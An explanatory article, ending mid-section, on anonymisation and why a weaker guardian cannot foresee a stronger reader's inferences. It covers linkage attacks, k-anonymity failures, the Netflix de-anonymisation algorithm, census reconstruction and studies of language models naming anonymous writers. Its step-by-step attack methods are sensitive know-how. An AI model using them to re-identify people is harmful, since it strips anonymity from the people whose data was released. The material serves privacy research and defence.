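# Can a weaker model reliably hide what a stronger model will be able to infer?

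## What it means to hide information from a more capable reader

Anonymisation means editing a text or dataset so that people can use it without learning certain facts, most often the identity of the people it describes. Hospitals anonymise patient records before sharing them with researchers, and statistical offices blur census tables before publishing them. For decades clerks, statisticians and simple software did this work. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do some of it too. They also make anonymisation easier to undo, because anyone can give one an anonymised text and ask what is missing.

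In every such case, a guardian, which may be a person, a model or a fixed rule, holds a text and a secret. The guardian alters the text to conceal the secret, then shares the altered version, called the release. A reader, whom researchers usually call the adversary or attacker, tries to recover the secret from the release and from background knowledge, meaning everything else the reader knows or can look up. The guardian can remove only the clues it recognises, so a more capable reader may be able to infer the secret from the clues that remain.

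### What guardians remove and what readers recover

Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022) marked up 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* to test anonymisation software. Their definitions of direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers are standard. A direct identifier, such as a full name or a bank account number, points to one person by itself. A quasi-identifier fits many people by itself but few when combined with other quasi-identifiers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU's privacy authority, gives an example in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) of a street where many passers-by wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one does both.

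Software finds most direct identifiers because they come in a limited number of kinds. There is no limit to the kinds of quasi-identifiers, which can include a person's profession, a scar, the number of their criminal convictions or a place they once visited. US health-privacy rules list 18 types of detail to remove from medical records, but Pilán and colleagues point out that the list is far from complete.

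A guardian of text has two basic techniques, redaction and rewriting. Redaction deletes or masks parts of a text and leaves the rest unchanged. Rewriting rewords or generalises, so that "12 March 1961" becomes "the early 1960s". Both reduce utility, the share of a text's value for its intended purpose that remains after protection. A medical researcher, for example, may need the dates that a cautious guardian deletes. Software that masks every date and place often removes details that would have exposed nobody and misses the occasional phrase that exposes someone.

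The kind of information a reader recovers also varies. Attribute inference means working out a trait that the text does not state. For example, a writer who mentions a Thanksgiving dinner in October probably lives in Canada. Re-identification means working out whose text or record it is. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, with pseudonyms replacing their user identifiers. Journalists identified one user from her searches, as d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*. A reconstruction attack works back from published statistics to the individual records behind them. In the EDPB's example, one report shows that a company's six engineers together earn €550,000 a year. Another shows that a team of five of them costs €480,000, so the sixth earns €70,000.

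A dataset can reveal private information about a person even when re-identification fails. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a dataset in which all ten men of a particular age and ethnicity in one postcode have cancer. Someone who knows such a man can learn his diagnosis without finding out which of the ten records is his.

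Researchers score readers by precision, the share of a reader's guesses that are right, and recall, the share of all targets that the reader correctly identifies. Suppose a reader faces 100 anonymous transcripts, names 20 people and gets 18 right. Its precision is 90% and its recall is 18%. Despite the low recall, 18 people have lost their anonymity, and the reader has good reason to trust its answers. By contrast, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) does not count a technique as effective if a reader uses it to infer the salaries of a whole workforce, gets one right and cannot tell which.

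Language models are fairly good at telling which of their guesses to trust. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built 822 synthetic interview transcripts from facts about real people and had models search the web to name those people. For the six strongest set-ups, 18 to 45% of all guesses were right, compared with 89 to 97% of the guesses the models had labelled as highly confident.

### Measuring a disclosure

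Measuring precision and recall requires many texts with known answers. A guardian with only one text to release instead needs to know how much the release will change a reader's beliefs. Statisticians call the reader's belief before the release the prior and the belief after it the posterior. *Prior-itizing Privacy* (2023) defines the posterior as the absolute disclosure risk and the ratio of posterior to prior as the relative disclosure risk.

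Comparing the posterior with the prior matters because readers often know a lot already. Jarmin and colleagues describe a neighbour who is almost certain of someone's race and marital status before a statistical office publishes a single, heavily distorted count of the national population. The neighbour learns nothing from the count and stays almost certain, so a guardian who looked only at the posterior would have to block it. The ratio of posterior to prior can also mislead on its own. A tenfold rise in confidence may be tolerable if it is from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand, but much less so if it is from one in twelve to ten in twelve.

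Suppose a company runs 40 plants, and an employee at one of them writes a memo about safety problems. Before head office circulates the memo, a guardian deletes the author's name and the plant's name and address, but leaves in a complaint about the ferry commute and a mention of equipment that a flood ruined in March. Staff reach only three of the 40 plants by ferry, and only one of those three flooded in March, so a reader who knows these facts can identify the plant.

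A reader with no other clue initially gives each plant a 1 in 40 chance. With N equally likely candidates, the remaining uncertainty is log₂ N bits, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the right one if each question halves the number of candidates.

| | Plants that fit | Chance of naming the right plant | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 40 | 2.5% | 5.3 bits |
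| After it, by the guardian's count | 3 | 33% | 1.6 bits |
| After it, for a reader who knows of the flood | 1 | 100% | 0 bits |

The guardian has no information about the flood. It calculates that the memo reveals 3.7 of the 5.3 bits, leaving the reader a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. If company policy requires at least three possible candidates, the memo passes. The guardian's calculation is correct for a reader with the same information, but the actual reader also has information about the flood.

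The guardian also had no reason to delete the remark about the flood, which as far as it could tell fitted all three plants equally well. Rewriting the ferry as "a long commute" might have helped if some of the other 37 plants had also flooded that month, but the guardian could not know whether they had. The zero in the last row is based on the assumption that the memo is accurate and the reader remembers correctly, since a reader with a faulty memory can be completely certain of the wrong plant.

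### Where the reader's advantage comes from

The gap in the memo example was a single fact, but other gaps are wider and of a different kind. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* defines an attack so that a full specification must include the reader's resources, such as computing capability and outside information. For language models, it helps to split the capability gap into knowledge, reasoning, and tools or computing power.

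Knowledge is what the reader has learned before opening the release, and it need not go with general ability. A colleague from the flooded plant needs no skill to identify the memo, and may well be less capable than the guardian at any other task. For the same reason, Jarmin and colleagues warn against planning for only one type of reader. A guardian who thinks only of a company like Amazon, which already has people's addresses and purchases, may conclude that publishing them does no harm, and overlook the neighbours who don't have this information.

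Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, came close to separating the effect of reasoning, or combining clues, from that of knowledge. They gave language models single Reddit comments, without web access, and asked for the writer's username. They also asked each model how familiar it was with each account, and they varied the reasoning effort, which is how much step-by-step work a model does before it answers. On accounts that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 rated as very familiar, it named the right user for 88.1% of comments at the lowest effort and 89.0% at the highest. On accounts it knew a little, the figure rose from 8.0% to 38.2%, and on unfamiliar accounts it rose from zero to 7.7%. The middle group held only 19 accounts, so its exact figures deserve little weight, but it is plausible that extra reasoning helps most when a model has partial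 knowledge of an account, and much less when it knows the account well or not at all.

A reader can use outside help to infer what it could not work out alone. Someone who had never heard of the March flood could find it in a local newspaper within minutes. Wen and Li ran several models with and without web search. Without it, three models whose files anyone can download named 15 to 28% of the interviewees. With it, two of those three were among the five best set-ups, which all scored between 47 and 48%. Reasoning still mattered when the search tool stayed the same, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra went from 38.9% with reasoning switched off to 48.1% at the highest setting. Computing power also helps with tables of statistics, where a reader may have to solve for thousands of unknowns at once instead of a single engineer's salary. The EDPB describes a business partner that could not carry out a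 certain attack itself but could easily hire someone who can, and it counts the attack among that partner's means.

All of these gaps widen over time. A guardian works once, on the day of the release, while readers can return to a published text for as long as copies exist, and some of them will use models built after the guardian made its decision. In 2020, reviewers for the machine-learning conference ICML wrote their reports expecting that the authors they judged would not learn their names. Six years later, Desai and colleagues gave 15,136 of those reports to Claude Fable 5.2, a model that no test in 2020 could have included, and it named the right reviewer for 55% of them.

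The change can also come quickly. GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from April 2025, identified 42% of the interviewees in 143 transcripts from Wen and Li's collection using web search, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95%. The sample includes only transcripts whose interviewees at least one model had already identified, so both figures overstate the risk to an average interviewee, but the gap between them is still large. Background knowledge also grows, and a later leak or publication can supply the missing fact. The EDPB therefore advises guardians to build in safety margins and reassess old releases periodically. Reassessment helps when the guardian still controls access to the data, but not once strangers have copied the text.

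### Forecasts and guarantees

A guardian can predict what readers will infer and remove enough information to prevent those inferences, or it can use a release method whose guarantee holds for every reader, whatever they know.

Most anonymisation relies on a forecast of what a reader will be able to infer. A fixed list of identifiers is a simple forecast by whoever wrote it. More elaborate methods simulate the reader. In the procedure that *GRASP* (2026) builds on, a language model rewrites a text, an opposing model tries to infer private attributes from the result, and the first model then edits whatever still reveals them.

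People can also take the role of the reader, in what regulators call a motivated intruder test. D'Entremont and colleagues ran one on search data that Google must share with competing search engines under EU law. They write the risk as R = P(A) × P(D|A), the probability that someone attacks multiplied by the probability that the attack succeeds. Contracts and access controls lower the first probability, and changes to the data lower the second. The team picked 98,501 people who had attended conferences, sports events and the like, and tried to find their searches. They succeeded for 0.094% of them, taking an average of three hours and spending an average of €105 per confirmed match. That was below the 0.47% they had set beforehand as the limit for an insignificant risk.

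This is careful work, but its conclusion depends on several assumptions. The limit of 0.47% assumes five independent teams of attackers. The team also assumed, without testing, that software would catch at least 88% of the direct identifiers in the queries. If someone devises a better attack next year, P(D|A) will rise even though the data hasn't changed.

The EDPB acknowledges that assessors who judge each reader's abilities separately may declare data anonymous simply because they are unaware of something that one reader can do. The draft guidelines offer a more cautious test, which assumes that every reader can do whatever any reader can. This avoids errors about which reader can do what, but the assessor still has to know which attacks exist. Jarmin and colleagues argue that a statistical agency's method of assessment should not depend on its staff being better than real attackers at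 finding attacks. A weaker model that checks what a stronger reader could infer from its release depends on being better than that reader at finding attacks. This is a form of the problem that researchers study in weak-to-strong supervision, where a less capable system oversees a more capable one.

A guarantee holds however capable the reader is. Suppose head office replaced every safety memo with the same standard notice: "One of our plants has reported a problem." The notice would be identical whichever of the 40 plants had reported, so even a very clever reader could not use its wording to judge one plant more likely than another. It would also be nearly useless to anyone trying to fix the problem. Differential privacy, a property of some randomised methods of releasing data, is less drastic. It limits how much any one person's data can change what is released. Jarmin and colleagues, most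 of them US Census Bureau staff defending a method the Bureau had adopted, stress that the usual forms of differential privacy hold whatever beliefs an attacker starts with.

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they could not learn without it. Dwork and Naor proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that no useful database can meet a natural formal version of this goal, because readers may have side information. For example, if a reader knows that a woman is two inches shorter than the average for her country, a published table of average heights reveals her height, even if nobody measured her for the table. A workable guarantee has to be narrower, such as a limit on how much including her own record adds to what a reader can learn about her.

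Even the narrower promise is hard to make for ordinary prose without ruining the text. People who release text therefore often settle for what *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) calls a "weaker but more operational" standard, under which a simulated adversary with some background knowledge tries to infer the secrets. Past releases have tested both approaches. The Census Bureau published its 2020 tables under a formal guarantee. For its 2010 tables, it relied on forecasts of what readers could infer, as did the people who released the hospital records, film ratings, forum comments and interview transcripts from which readers have since recovered hidden information.

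## Hospital records and film ratings: identification by linking datasets

In the mid-1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, deleted names and other direct identifiers from the hospital records of about 135,000 employees and family members. Nearly a hundred details of each visit remained, including the diagnosis, the medication and the patient's postcode, birth date and sex. The commission believed the records were anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry.

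Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Governor William Weld lived. The list gave each voter's name, address, postcode, birth date and sex. As Sweeney recounts in *k-Anonymity* (2002), six people on it had Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and only one lived in his postcode. The hospital record with the same three details therefore appeared to be the governor's. Researchers use the term "linkage attack" for matching a released dataset with another that includes names.

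The same linking method could work on most Americans. Sweeney's *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) estimates from the 1990 census that postcode, sex and full birth date were enough to single out 87% of the US population, or 216 million people. With town instead of postcode, the share was still 53%. Philippe Golle later repeated the postcode estimate with the 2000 census and got 63%. The shares are high because sex and birth date have about 58,000 possible combinations over eighty years, while even Weld's crowded postcode had only about 35,000 residents. Some people are harder to single out, however. About a thousand 20-year-old men lived in that postcode, which is near Harvard, and only about 6% of them shared their birth date with no one else in the group.

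### Was the governor an easy target?

The epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones argued in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012) that the case proves much less than people think. Weld had collapsed on stage at a graduation ceremony in May 1996. Local television showed the footage repeatedly, and newspapers reported the hospital, the tests, the diagnosis of influenza and his discharge the next day. Anyone who read those reports could have picked out his record without a voter list.

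Barth-Jones also argued that the voter list could not have proved the identification, because it covered only 54,805 of the city's roughly 99,000 residents. An unregistered man of Weld's age in the same postcode might have shared his birthday. About 150 to 175 men of that age lived there. If there were 174, the chance that none of the other 173 had Weld's birthday is (364/365)¹⁷³, or 62%. If there were 150, it is 66%.

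This calculation overstates how well the commission's data protected Weld, because it counts every man of his age, including the registered voters whom the voter list had already ruled out. About 35% of the city's adults were missing from the list. If the same was true of men of fifty, about 60 possible doubles remain, and the chance that Weld had none rises to about 85%. A double would also have confused Sweeney only if the double also had a record in the state employees' data.

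Barth-Jones's argument is stronger for everyone else. A reader seldom knows whether a stranger has been in hospital, or who insures him. Barth-Jones estimates that about 29% of Cambridge's residents were both on the voter list and likely to be unique by the three details, and few of them would have been in the hospital data. Since 2003, US health-privacy rules have also offered hospitals a standard method that cuts birth dates to the year and postcodes to the first three digits. Under that method, about 7,300 men would have matched Weld. In 2011 a team working for the US health department tried to identify people in about 15,000 records prepared this way, using commercial data instead of a cheap voter list, and the hospitals confirmed two correct matches.

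Those results are good, but they cover only one attack. The new rules blur the details that Sweeney had used, and the attack still works where people publish them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* describes a later study in which Sweeney used birth date, postcode and sex to name participants in a public genetics project. The forum, a think tank, defends anonymisation and blames poor practice. The newspaper reports do not help the commission's case either, since they were a second source that it had failed to consider. Most patients never make the news, but many have a colleague or relative who knows what day they went into hospital.

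### Hiding each record in a group

Sweeney's remedy was to make every match lead to several records. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k rows. The guardian achieves this by generalising or deleting values.

*ℓ-Diversity*, by Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, gives an example with twelve patients at an invented hospital. The quasi-identifiers are postcode, age and nationality, and at first no two patients share all three. The guardian widens the postcodes and ages and deletes nationality, but leaves the medical condition unchanged because researchers need it.

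| Patients | Original postcode and age | Published postcode and age | Published condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 13053, 28; 13068, 29; 13068, 21; 13053, 23 | 13000–13099, under 30 | heart disease (2), viral infection (2) |
| 5–8 | 14853, 50; 14853, 55; 14850, 47; 14850, 49 | 14850–14859, 40 or over | cancer (1), heart disease (1), viral infection (2) |
| 9–12 | 13053, 31; 13053, 37; 13068, 36; 13068, 35 | 13000–13099, 30 to 39 | cancer (4) |

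Each published combination now covers four rows, so the table is 4-anonymous. A reader with a complete voter list could narrow a patient down to four records and no further.

That does not protect patients 9 to 12, who all have cancer. Anyone who can place a neighbour in that group learns his diagnosis, as with the ten men in Jarmin and colleagues' example. Such groups occur by chance in any large table. Suppose 60,000 people each have one of three equally common conditions, and the guardian sorts them into 12,000 groups of five. The chance that all five members of a group share a condition is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81, so about 148 groups will reveal the conditions of about 740 people.

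Machanavajjhala and colleagues therefore proposed ℓ-diversity, which requires each group to contain a good mix of sensitive values. In a simple version, no value may account for more than 1/ℓ of a group. The first two groups in the table pass for ℓ = 2, and the cancer group fails.

A group that passes can still reveal a patient's condition. Suppose a reader knows that a 21-year-old Japanese woman is among patients 1 to 4. Heart disease is very rare in Japan, so she almost certainly has a viral infection. If the group had more conditions, the reader would have to rule out more of them to infer hers. The guardian can choose ℓ without guessing what the reader knows, but it still has to guess how much the reader knows.

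### Two safe releases

A second hospital can supply the missing knowledge without meaning to. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, imagine that Alice, aged 28, has visited two hospitals in the same city. Each publishes an anonymised table. Her employer knows her age and postcode, and finds her group in both:

- In the first table, four patients fit. Their conditions are AIDS, heart disease and viral infection.
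- In the second, six patients fit. Their conditions are AIDS, tuberculosis, flu and cancer.

Only AIDS appears in both lists. The first table is 4-anonymous and the second is 6-anonymous, so each hospital has met its standard. Neither could have found the problem by inspecting its own table.

To see how often this happens, Ganta and colleagues drew two samples from each of two census databases, with 5,000 people in common, and anonymised the samples separately. The secret was each person's occupation. With k set to 5, the reader could work out the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in the first database and about 60% in the second. The reader could narrow the occupation down to four possibilities for more than 60% in the first and about 95% in the second. The second database distinguished 247 occupations and the first only 14, so two groups from the second were less likely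 to have several occupations in common.

Larger groups protected people better but made the data less useful. Adding ℓ-diversity to one of the databases raised the average group size from 45 people to about 450. A stricter rule called t-closeness, which requires the mix of sensitive values in each group to resemble the mix in the whole table, raised it to nearly 1,300. Both still left a considerable share of people exposed. Ganta and colleagues assumed that the reader can tell which group a person belongs to, which is true of many anonymisation methods but not all. They also point out that nobody had designed these methods for cases where other organisations publish data on the same people. Hospitals are in this situation, and they rarely know what the other organisations are about to release.

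### Learning from the guardian's method

The attacks described so far rely on outside facts about the people in the table. *Minimality Attack in Privacy Preserving Data Publishing* (Wong, Fu and colleagues, 2007) showed that a reader can also exploit knowledge of how the anonymisation software works. Such software is designed to alter the data as little as possible, so a reader can infer that anything it blurred needed to be blurred.

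Their example has seven patients, two of whom have HIV. Two of the seven, Andre and Kim, share one set of quasi-identifiers, and the other five share another. The rule is that at most half of any group may have HIV. The guardian merges everyone into a single group of seven, where the share is 2 in 7, and publishes that. A reader who has the voter list knows who belonged to which original group, and can go through the possibilities:

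| Who has HIV | Share among Andre and Kim | Share among the other five | Would the guardian have merged the groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the other five | 0 | 2 in 5 | No |
| One from each group | 1 in 2 | 1 in 5 | No |
| Andre and Kim | 2 in 2 | 0 | Yes |

The guardian did merge them, so Andre and Kim have HIV. If the guardian had blurred the table for no reason, the reader would have learned nothing from the merger.

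Wong and colleagues tried this on 45,222 real census records, treating a very low level of schooling as the secret. The rule was supposed to cap the reader's confidence about any person's secret at 50%. For the records that the attack exposed, that confidence averaged about 90%, and the computation took roughly three minutes on an ordinary computer of the time. They also proposed a repair in which the guardian first forms groups without looking at the sensitive column, then falsifies some sensitive values in any group that lacks variety.

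The repair protects the sensitive column, but Cohen's *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (2022) showed that it does not protect the quasi-identifiers themselves. Suppose a table records only whether people are old and whether they are rich, and the guardian wants matching groups of two. It publishes two rows as "old, wealth hidden". If both people had been rich, or neither, the rows would already have matched and the guardian would have had no reason to hide their wealth. The reader can therefore infer that one is rich and the other is not, which restores both original rows.

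Cohen proved that k-anonymity can fail even when a very cautious guardian treats every column as a quasi-identifier. That precaution was the one defence k-anonymity had left, because it avoids the problem of deciding which columns are quasi-identifiers. For some kinds of data, a reader can undo much of the generalisation done by any method that works in fixed steps (city to country to continent, say) and never generalises more than it must. In one construction, the reader recovers every value in every row with a probability as close to certainty as one likes. Cohen built the data for these proofs, and concedes that the data in that construction are contrived. He did not test real anonymisation software, and he knew of no free package that guarantees to generalise as little as possible. The proofs therefore rule out a general guarantee, but they do not show how often real tables would be vulnerable.

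His other attack was on a real dataset. Harvard and MIT had published records of 476,532 students from their online courses on the EdX platform. Professors of computer science and statistics had overseen the anonymisation, which mattered because defenders had argued that critics only broke data prepared by amateurs. The team chose k = 5. It checked each course separately, looking at a student's sex, birth year, country, enrolment and number of forum posts in that course, and then checked the list of courses each student took. It never checked all these details together, although it accepted that any of them might be public. The combined details made 33,925 students unique. Many students had left their age or sex blank, so some of the 33,925 might actually match another student, but 9,125 were still unique even if a blank could stand for any value.

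Cohen then tried to identify students as a curious employer might. On LinkedIn, the professional networking site, people list the certificates they have earned and leave out the courses they dropped. He paid $119.95 for a month's subscription, searched for 135 students and found three, each of whom had failed to complete a course. He is 90 to 95% confident in the matches, but ethics rules prevented him from contacting the students to check. Three matches out of 135 is a small number, but they counter the claim that only badly prepared data are vulnerable to such attacks.

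### How the Netflix attack works

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, offered $1 million for a better way to predict which films its customers would like. It published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for contestants to use, with the date of each rating but no names. Netflix assured customers on its website that even if they knew all their own ratings and dates, they "probably couldn't identify them reliably", because the release was only a small sample and some of the data had been altered.

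In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) asked how much a reader would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. The reader starts with a few films the subscriber has seen, with rough ratings and dates, some of which may be wrong. The attack then has three steps.

1. **Score every record.** For each film the reader knows about, the program compares the rating and date with those in the record. The closer they are, the more the film adds to the score, and the credit shrinks exponentially as the gap grows, on a scale of 1.5 stars for ratings and 30 days for dates. Because the program adds up credit over all the films, one wrong entry cannot rule out the right record.
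2. **Give rare films more weight.** The program multiplies each film's credit by 1/log n, where n is the number of subscribers who rated it. A film that 100 people rated therefore counts two and a half times as much as one that 100,000 people rated.
3. **Require a clear winner.** The program subtracts the second-best score from the best and divides by the standard deviation of all the scores. If the result is below 1.5, it reports no match.

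The third step deals with Netflix's point about sampling. The company had published the records of only about one subscriber in eight, so the person the reader was looking for might be missing, and a stranger would then have the highest score. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested the step by deleting the target's record and running the program again. With high probability, it correctly reported no match.

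They tested the program by taking records from the release, giving it a few entries from each with errors added, and counting how often it found the right record.

| What the reader knows | Subscribers identified |
|---|---|
| 8 films, 2 of which may be wrong, with dates up to 14 days off | 99% |
| 2 films, with dates up to 3 days off | 68% |
| 8 films outside the 500 most popular, 2 of which may be wrong, with no dates | 84% |

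For the 32% of people whom the program could not identify from two films, those films still reduced the uncertainty from about 19 bits to about 3, the equivalent of choosing among eight equally likely people. The alterations that Netflix mentioned made little difference. Narayanan and Shmatikov obtained the true ratings of two acquaintances and found that at most 1 of 306 ratings had been changed for one and 5 of 229 for the other.

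These percentages apply to a reader who already has the facts about the films, so they do not measure how many subscribers a real attacker could have named. To test a real source of such facts, Narayanan and Shmatikov used the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people post ratings publicly, often under their own names. The site's terms of use limited them to a few dozen users. Two of those users matched Netflix records, with best scores 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the runner-up. For nearly all the others, the lead was no more than 2. Nobody confirmed the two matches, but leads that large are very hard to attribute to chance. One of the two matched Netflix records included ratings the user had not posted on IMDb. Among them were strong opinions of political documentaries and films about Jesus, from which a reader could guess at his politics and religion.

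### Why the guardians misjudged the risk

The insurance commission and Netflix had each sorted their columns into those that identify people and those that do not. The commission treated birth dates as harmless, and Netflix treated everything except customer details that way. Whether a column is harmless depends on what data other people hold, which neither could determine from its own data. Sweeney recognized this early, calling anonymity a matter of the "eye of the beholder" in a paper on the Massachusetts records. Yet k-anonymity assumes that the data holder can tell which of its columns also appear elsewhere. She stated this assumption openly, conceded that a data holder cannot always know what each recipient knows, and suggested contracts and policies to address that gap.

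The commission could have checked its records against the voter list, which was for sale and had the same columns for everyone on it. Netflix had a harder problem, because the facts that could identify a subscriber differed from one subscriber to the next. A colleague might have heard a subscriber mention two obscure films, and those two ratings would identify that subscriber and nobody else. Narayanan and Shmatikov conclude that the guardian of such data cannot tell in advance which columns a reader will know.

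Netflix also could not have protected subscribers by treating every film as a quasi-identifier and making the records within each group identical. If most subscribers' lists of rated films were combined with anyone else's in the release, fewer than half of the titles would appear on both lists. To make even five such records identical, Netflix would have had to delete most of the data the contestants needed.

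## The 2010 US census: records rebuilt from published tables

The Massachusetts insurance commission and Netflix each released rows of data about individual people. The US Census Bureau released such rows from its 2010 census for only a 10% sample of the population, with little geographic detail. It published most of its results as counts, such as the number of women aged 25 to 29 in a particular census block, the smallest area the Bureau uses. About 6.2 million blocks had residents in 2010, and some had only one resident. The Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about 308.7 million people, under a law that forbids it to publish anything from which someone could identify an individual's answers.

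### How the Bureau protected the tables

The Bureau protected the data mainly by swapping, which meant exchanging the locations of two households in the data before producing any tables. It paired households with the same number of people and the same number of adults, so a swap left each block's population unchanged. It could swap almost any household, but it favoured those in small blocks and those with a member whose race was unique in the block. PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census*, a guide from a US population research group, describes a white couple on Liberty Island, New York, whose data the Bureau swapped with those of an Asian household.

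In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) found that 96% of the records in the swapped file still agreed with the original answers on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, where the Bureau swapped more, 74% agreed.

The Bureau also grouped ages. Its main age table for each block had 23 bands, such as 25 to 29. But another table gave single years of age for young people, so a reader who combined the two could place every resident in one of 38 age groups.

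The Bureau thought this was enough because it assumed that counts reveal less than records. In the 10% sample of records, it would not identify an area with fewer than 100,000 people, or a category, such as a race, with fewer than 10,000 people nationwide. The main tables had no minimum. In their documentation, the Bureau told users not to assume that a count of one or two revealed anything about a specific person, since the household might really live somewhere else.

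The Bureau committee that approved the 2010 release called the problem of small blocks "real" and said it deserved attention in planning for 2020, as quoted in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (Abowd and Hawes, 2022).

### Turning counts back into records

Each published count can be written as an equation whose unknowns are the records behind it. Suppose a block has six residents and the Census Bureau publishes three tables about them.

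| Table | Published counts |
|---|---|
| Sex by age | 2 women, 1 girl, 1 man, 2 boys |
| Sex by race | 2 White females, 1 Black female, 1 White male, 2 Black males |
| Age by race | 1 White adult, 2 Black adults, 2 White children, 1 Black child |

No table gives sex, age and race together, so a reader has to work out eight numbers, one for each combination, such as White women or Black boys. The block has two women but only one Black female, so at least one of the women is White. It has only one White adult, so the other woman is Black. The girl must be White, because the only Black female is an adult. The man must be Black, because the only White adult is a woman. That leaves one White boy and one Black boy.

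A neighbour who knows that one girl lives on the block has now learned her race, which none of the tables lists. Without the third table, four sets of records would fit the remaining tables, and the girl would be Black in two of them.

Making the counts slightly wrong does not protect the records if a reader can get enough answers, as Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003. In the simplest version of their theorem, a database holds one secret bit for each of n people, such as whether they have a criminal record (1) or not (0). If the reader can ask how many people in any group have a 1, and every answer is off by at most E, the reader can recover the bits of all but 4E people.

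The proof starts with the reader finding any list of n bits that agrees with every answer to within E. At least one exists, because the true list meets this condition. Some people may have a true bit of 1 but a 0 on the reader's list. The true count for this group is its full size, and the count on the reader's list is zero. Both counts are within E of the published answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same argument applies to people with the opposite error, so the list is wrong about at most 4E people. With 1,000 people and answers that are off by up to 5, the reader gets at least 980 people right.

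This version requires an answer for every possible group and an impractically long search. Dinur and Nissim also proved a practical version in which the reader asks about random groups. If the errors are much smaller than √n, only modestly more than n questions are enough to recover almost every bit in a reasonable time. The theorem does not directly show that the 2010 tables were unsafe, because the Bureau chose which counts to publish and a reader could not ask for others. Someone had to try reconstructing the records from those counts to find out how much they revealed.

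### The Bureau's attack on its own tables

Abowd and colleagues, all Census Bureau employees or contractors, used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables to rebuild a record of each resident's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. The 34 sets contained about 5 billion independent counts, or 16 for each resident. The team rebuilt the records with integer programming, a method for finding whole numbers that satisfy a large set of equations.

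They then calculated how much any other solution could differ from theirs. In 70% of inhabited blocks, with 97 million residents, only one set of records fitted the tables when ages were in the 38 groups. Those records must therefore be identical to the ones in the Bureau's swapped file, and anyone can verify this from public data. Small blocks were the most exposed. Among people in blocks with fewer than ten residents, 99% lived in a block with a single solution, compared with 11% in blocks of 100 to 249. The number of tables mattered too, as in the example of the six residents. Leaving out two of the 34 reduced the number of people in single-solution blocks from 97 million to 83 million.

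Nationwide, the reconstructed records matched the swapped file for 95% of residents when ages were compared by group and 48% when exact ages were compared. They matched the original answers for 92% and 47%, respectively.

These records had no names, so the team carried out a linkage attack, matching them by block, sex and age to commercial databases. The Bureau had acquired these databases around 2010, and they listed names and addresses but not race or ethnicity. A re-identification counted as confirmed if the race and ethnicity in the reconstructed record matched what the named person had reported in the census. The commercial data contained many errors, so the team repeated the test with identities, blocks, sexes and ages from the census itself, to represent a reader with excellent outside information.

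| Source of identities | People in source | Linked to a record | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial databases | 286.7 million | 166.1 million | 68.5 million | 41% |
| Census | 276.0 million | 267.8 million | 208.5 million | 78% |

John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called an earlier version of these results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming", according to the blog post *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021).

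### Could guessing do as well?

The Bureau first presented its results without saying how many matches would occur by chance. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, tried to estimate that number. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with random residents and searched each block for random combinations of age and sex. In 52.6% of cases, someone on the block matched. Neighbours also tend to be of the same race, so assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block is right for 77.8% of people. Multiplying the two figures gives an expected match rate of 40.9% without any reconstruction, compared with the 46.5% the Bureau had reported.

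This comparison uses exact ages, which most of the block tables do not give, so it makes the reconstruction look weaker than it is. Ruggles and Van Riper themselves write that anyone can rearrange one of the published tables into individual records with near-perfect accuracy, though with ages in five-year groups. Both sides therefore agree that the tables reveal almost all of the swapped file apart from exact ages. Chance also accounts for far fewer of the matches in small blocks. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, random guesses matched someone's age and sex 2.6% of the time, while the Bureau's early reconstruction matched just over 20% on age, sex, race and ethnicity.

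The objection to the re-identification figures is stronger. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, predicted that each person had the majority race and ethnicity of their block. He called this a "simple inference non-attack", because census tables are meant to show what most people on a block are like.

Abowd and colleagues later ran the same comparison and confirmed his claim about the national totals. With the commercial databases, guessing the most common race and ethnicity was correct for 76.3 million people, almost 8 million more than the reconstruction. With the census's own identities, guessing had a precision of 76.6%, compared with 77.9% for the reconstruction. The totals of 68.5 million and 208.5 million are therefore very little help in judging how much the tables disclosed. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025) points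 out that a reconstruction's success measures absolute disclosure risk, which includes what the reader could have worked out anyway.

### People who differ from their neighbours

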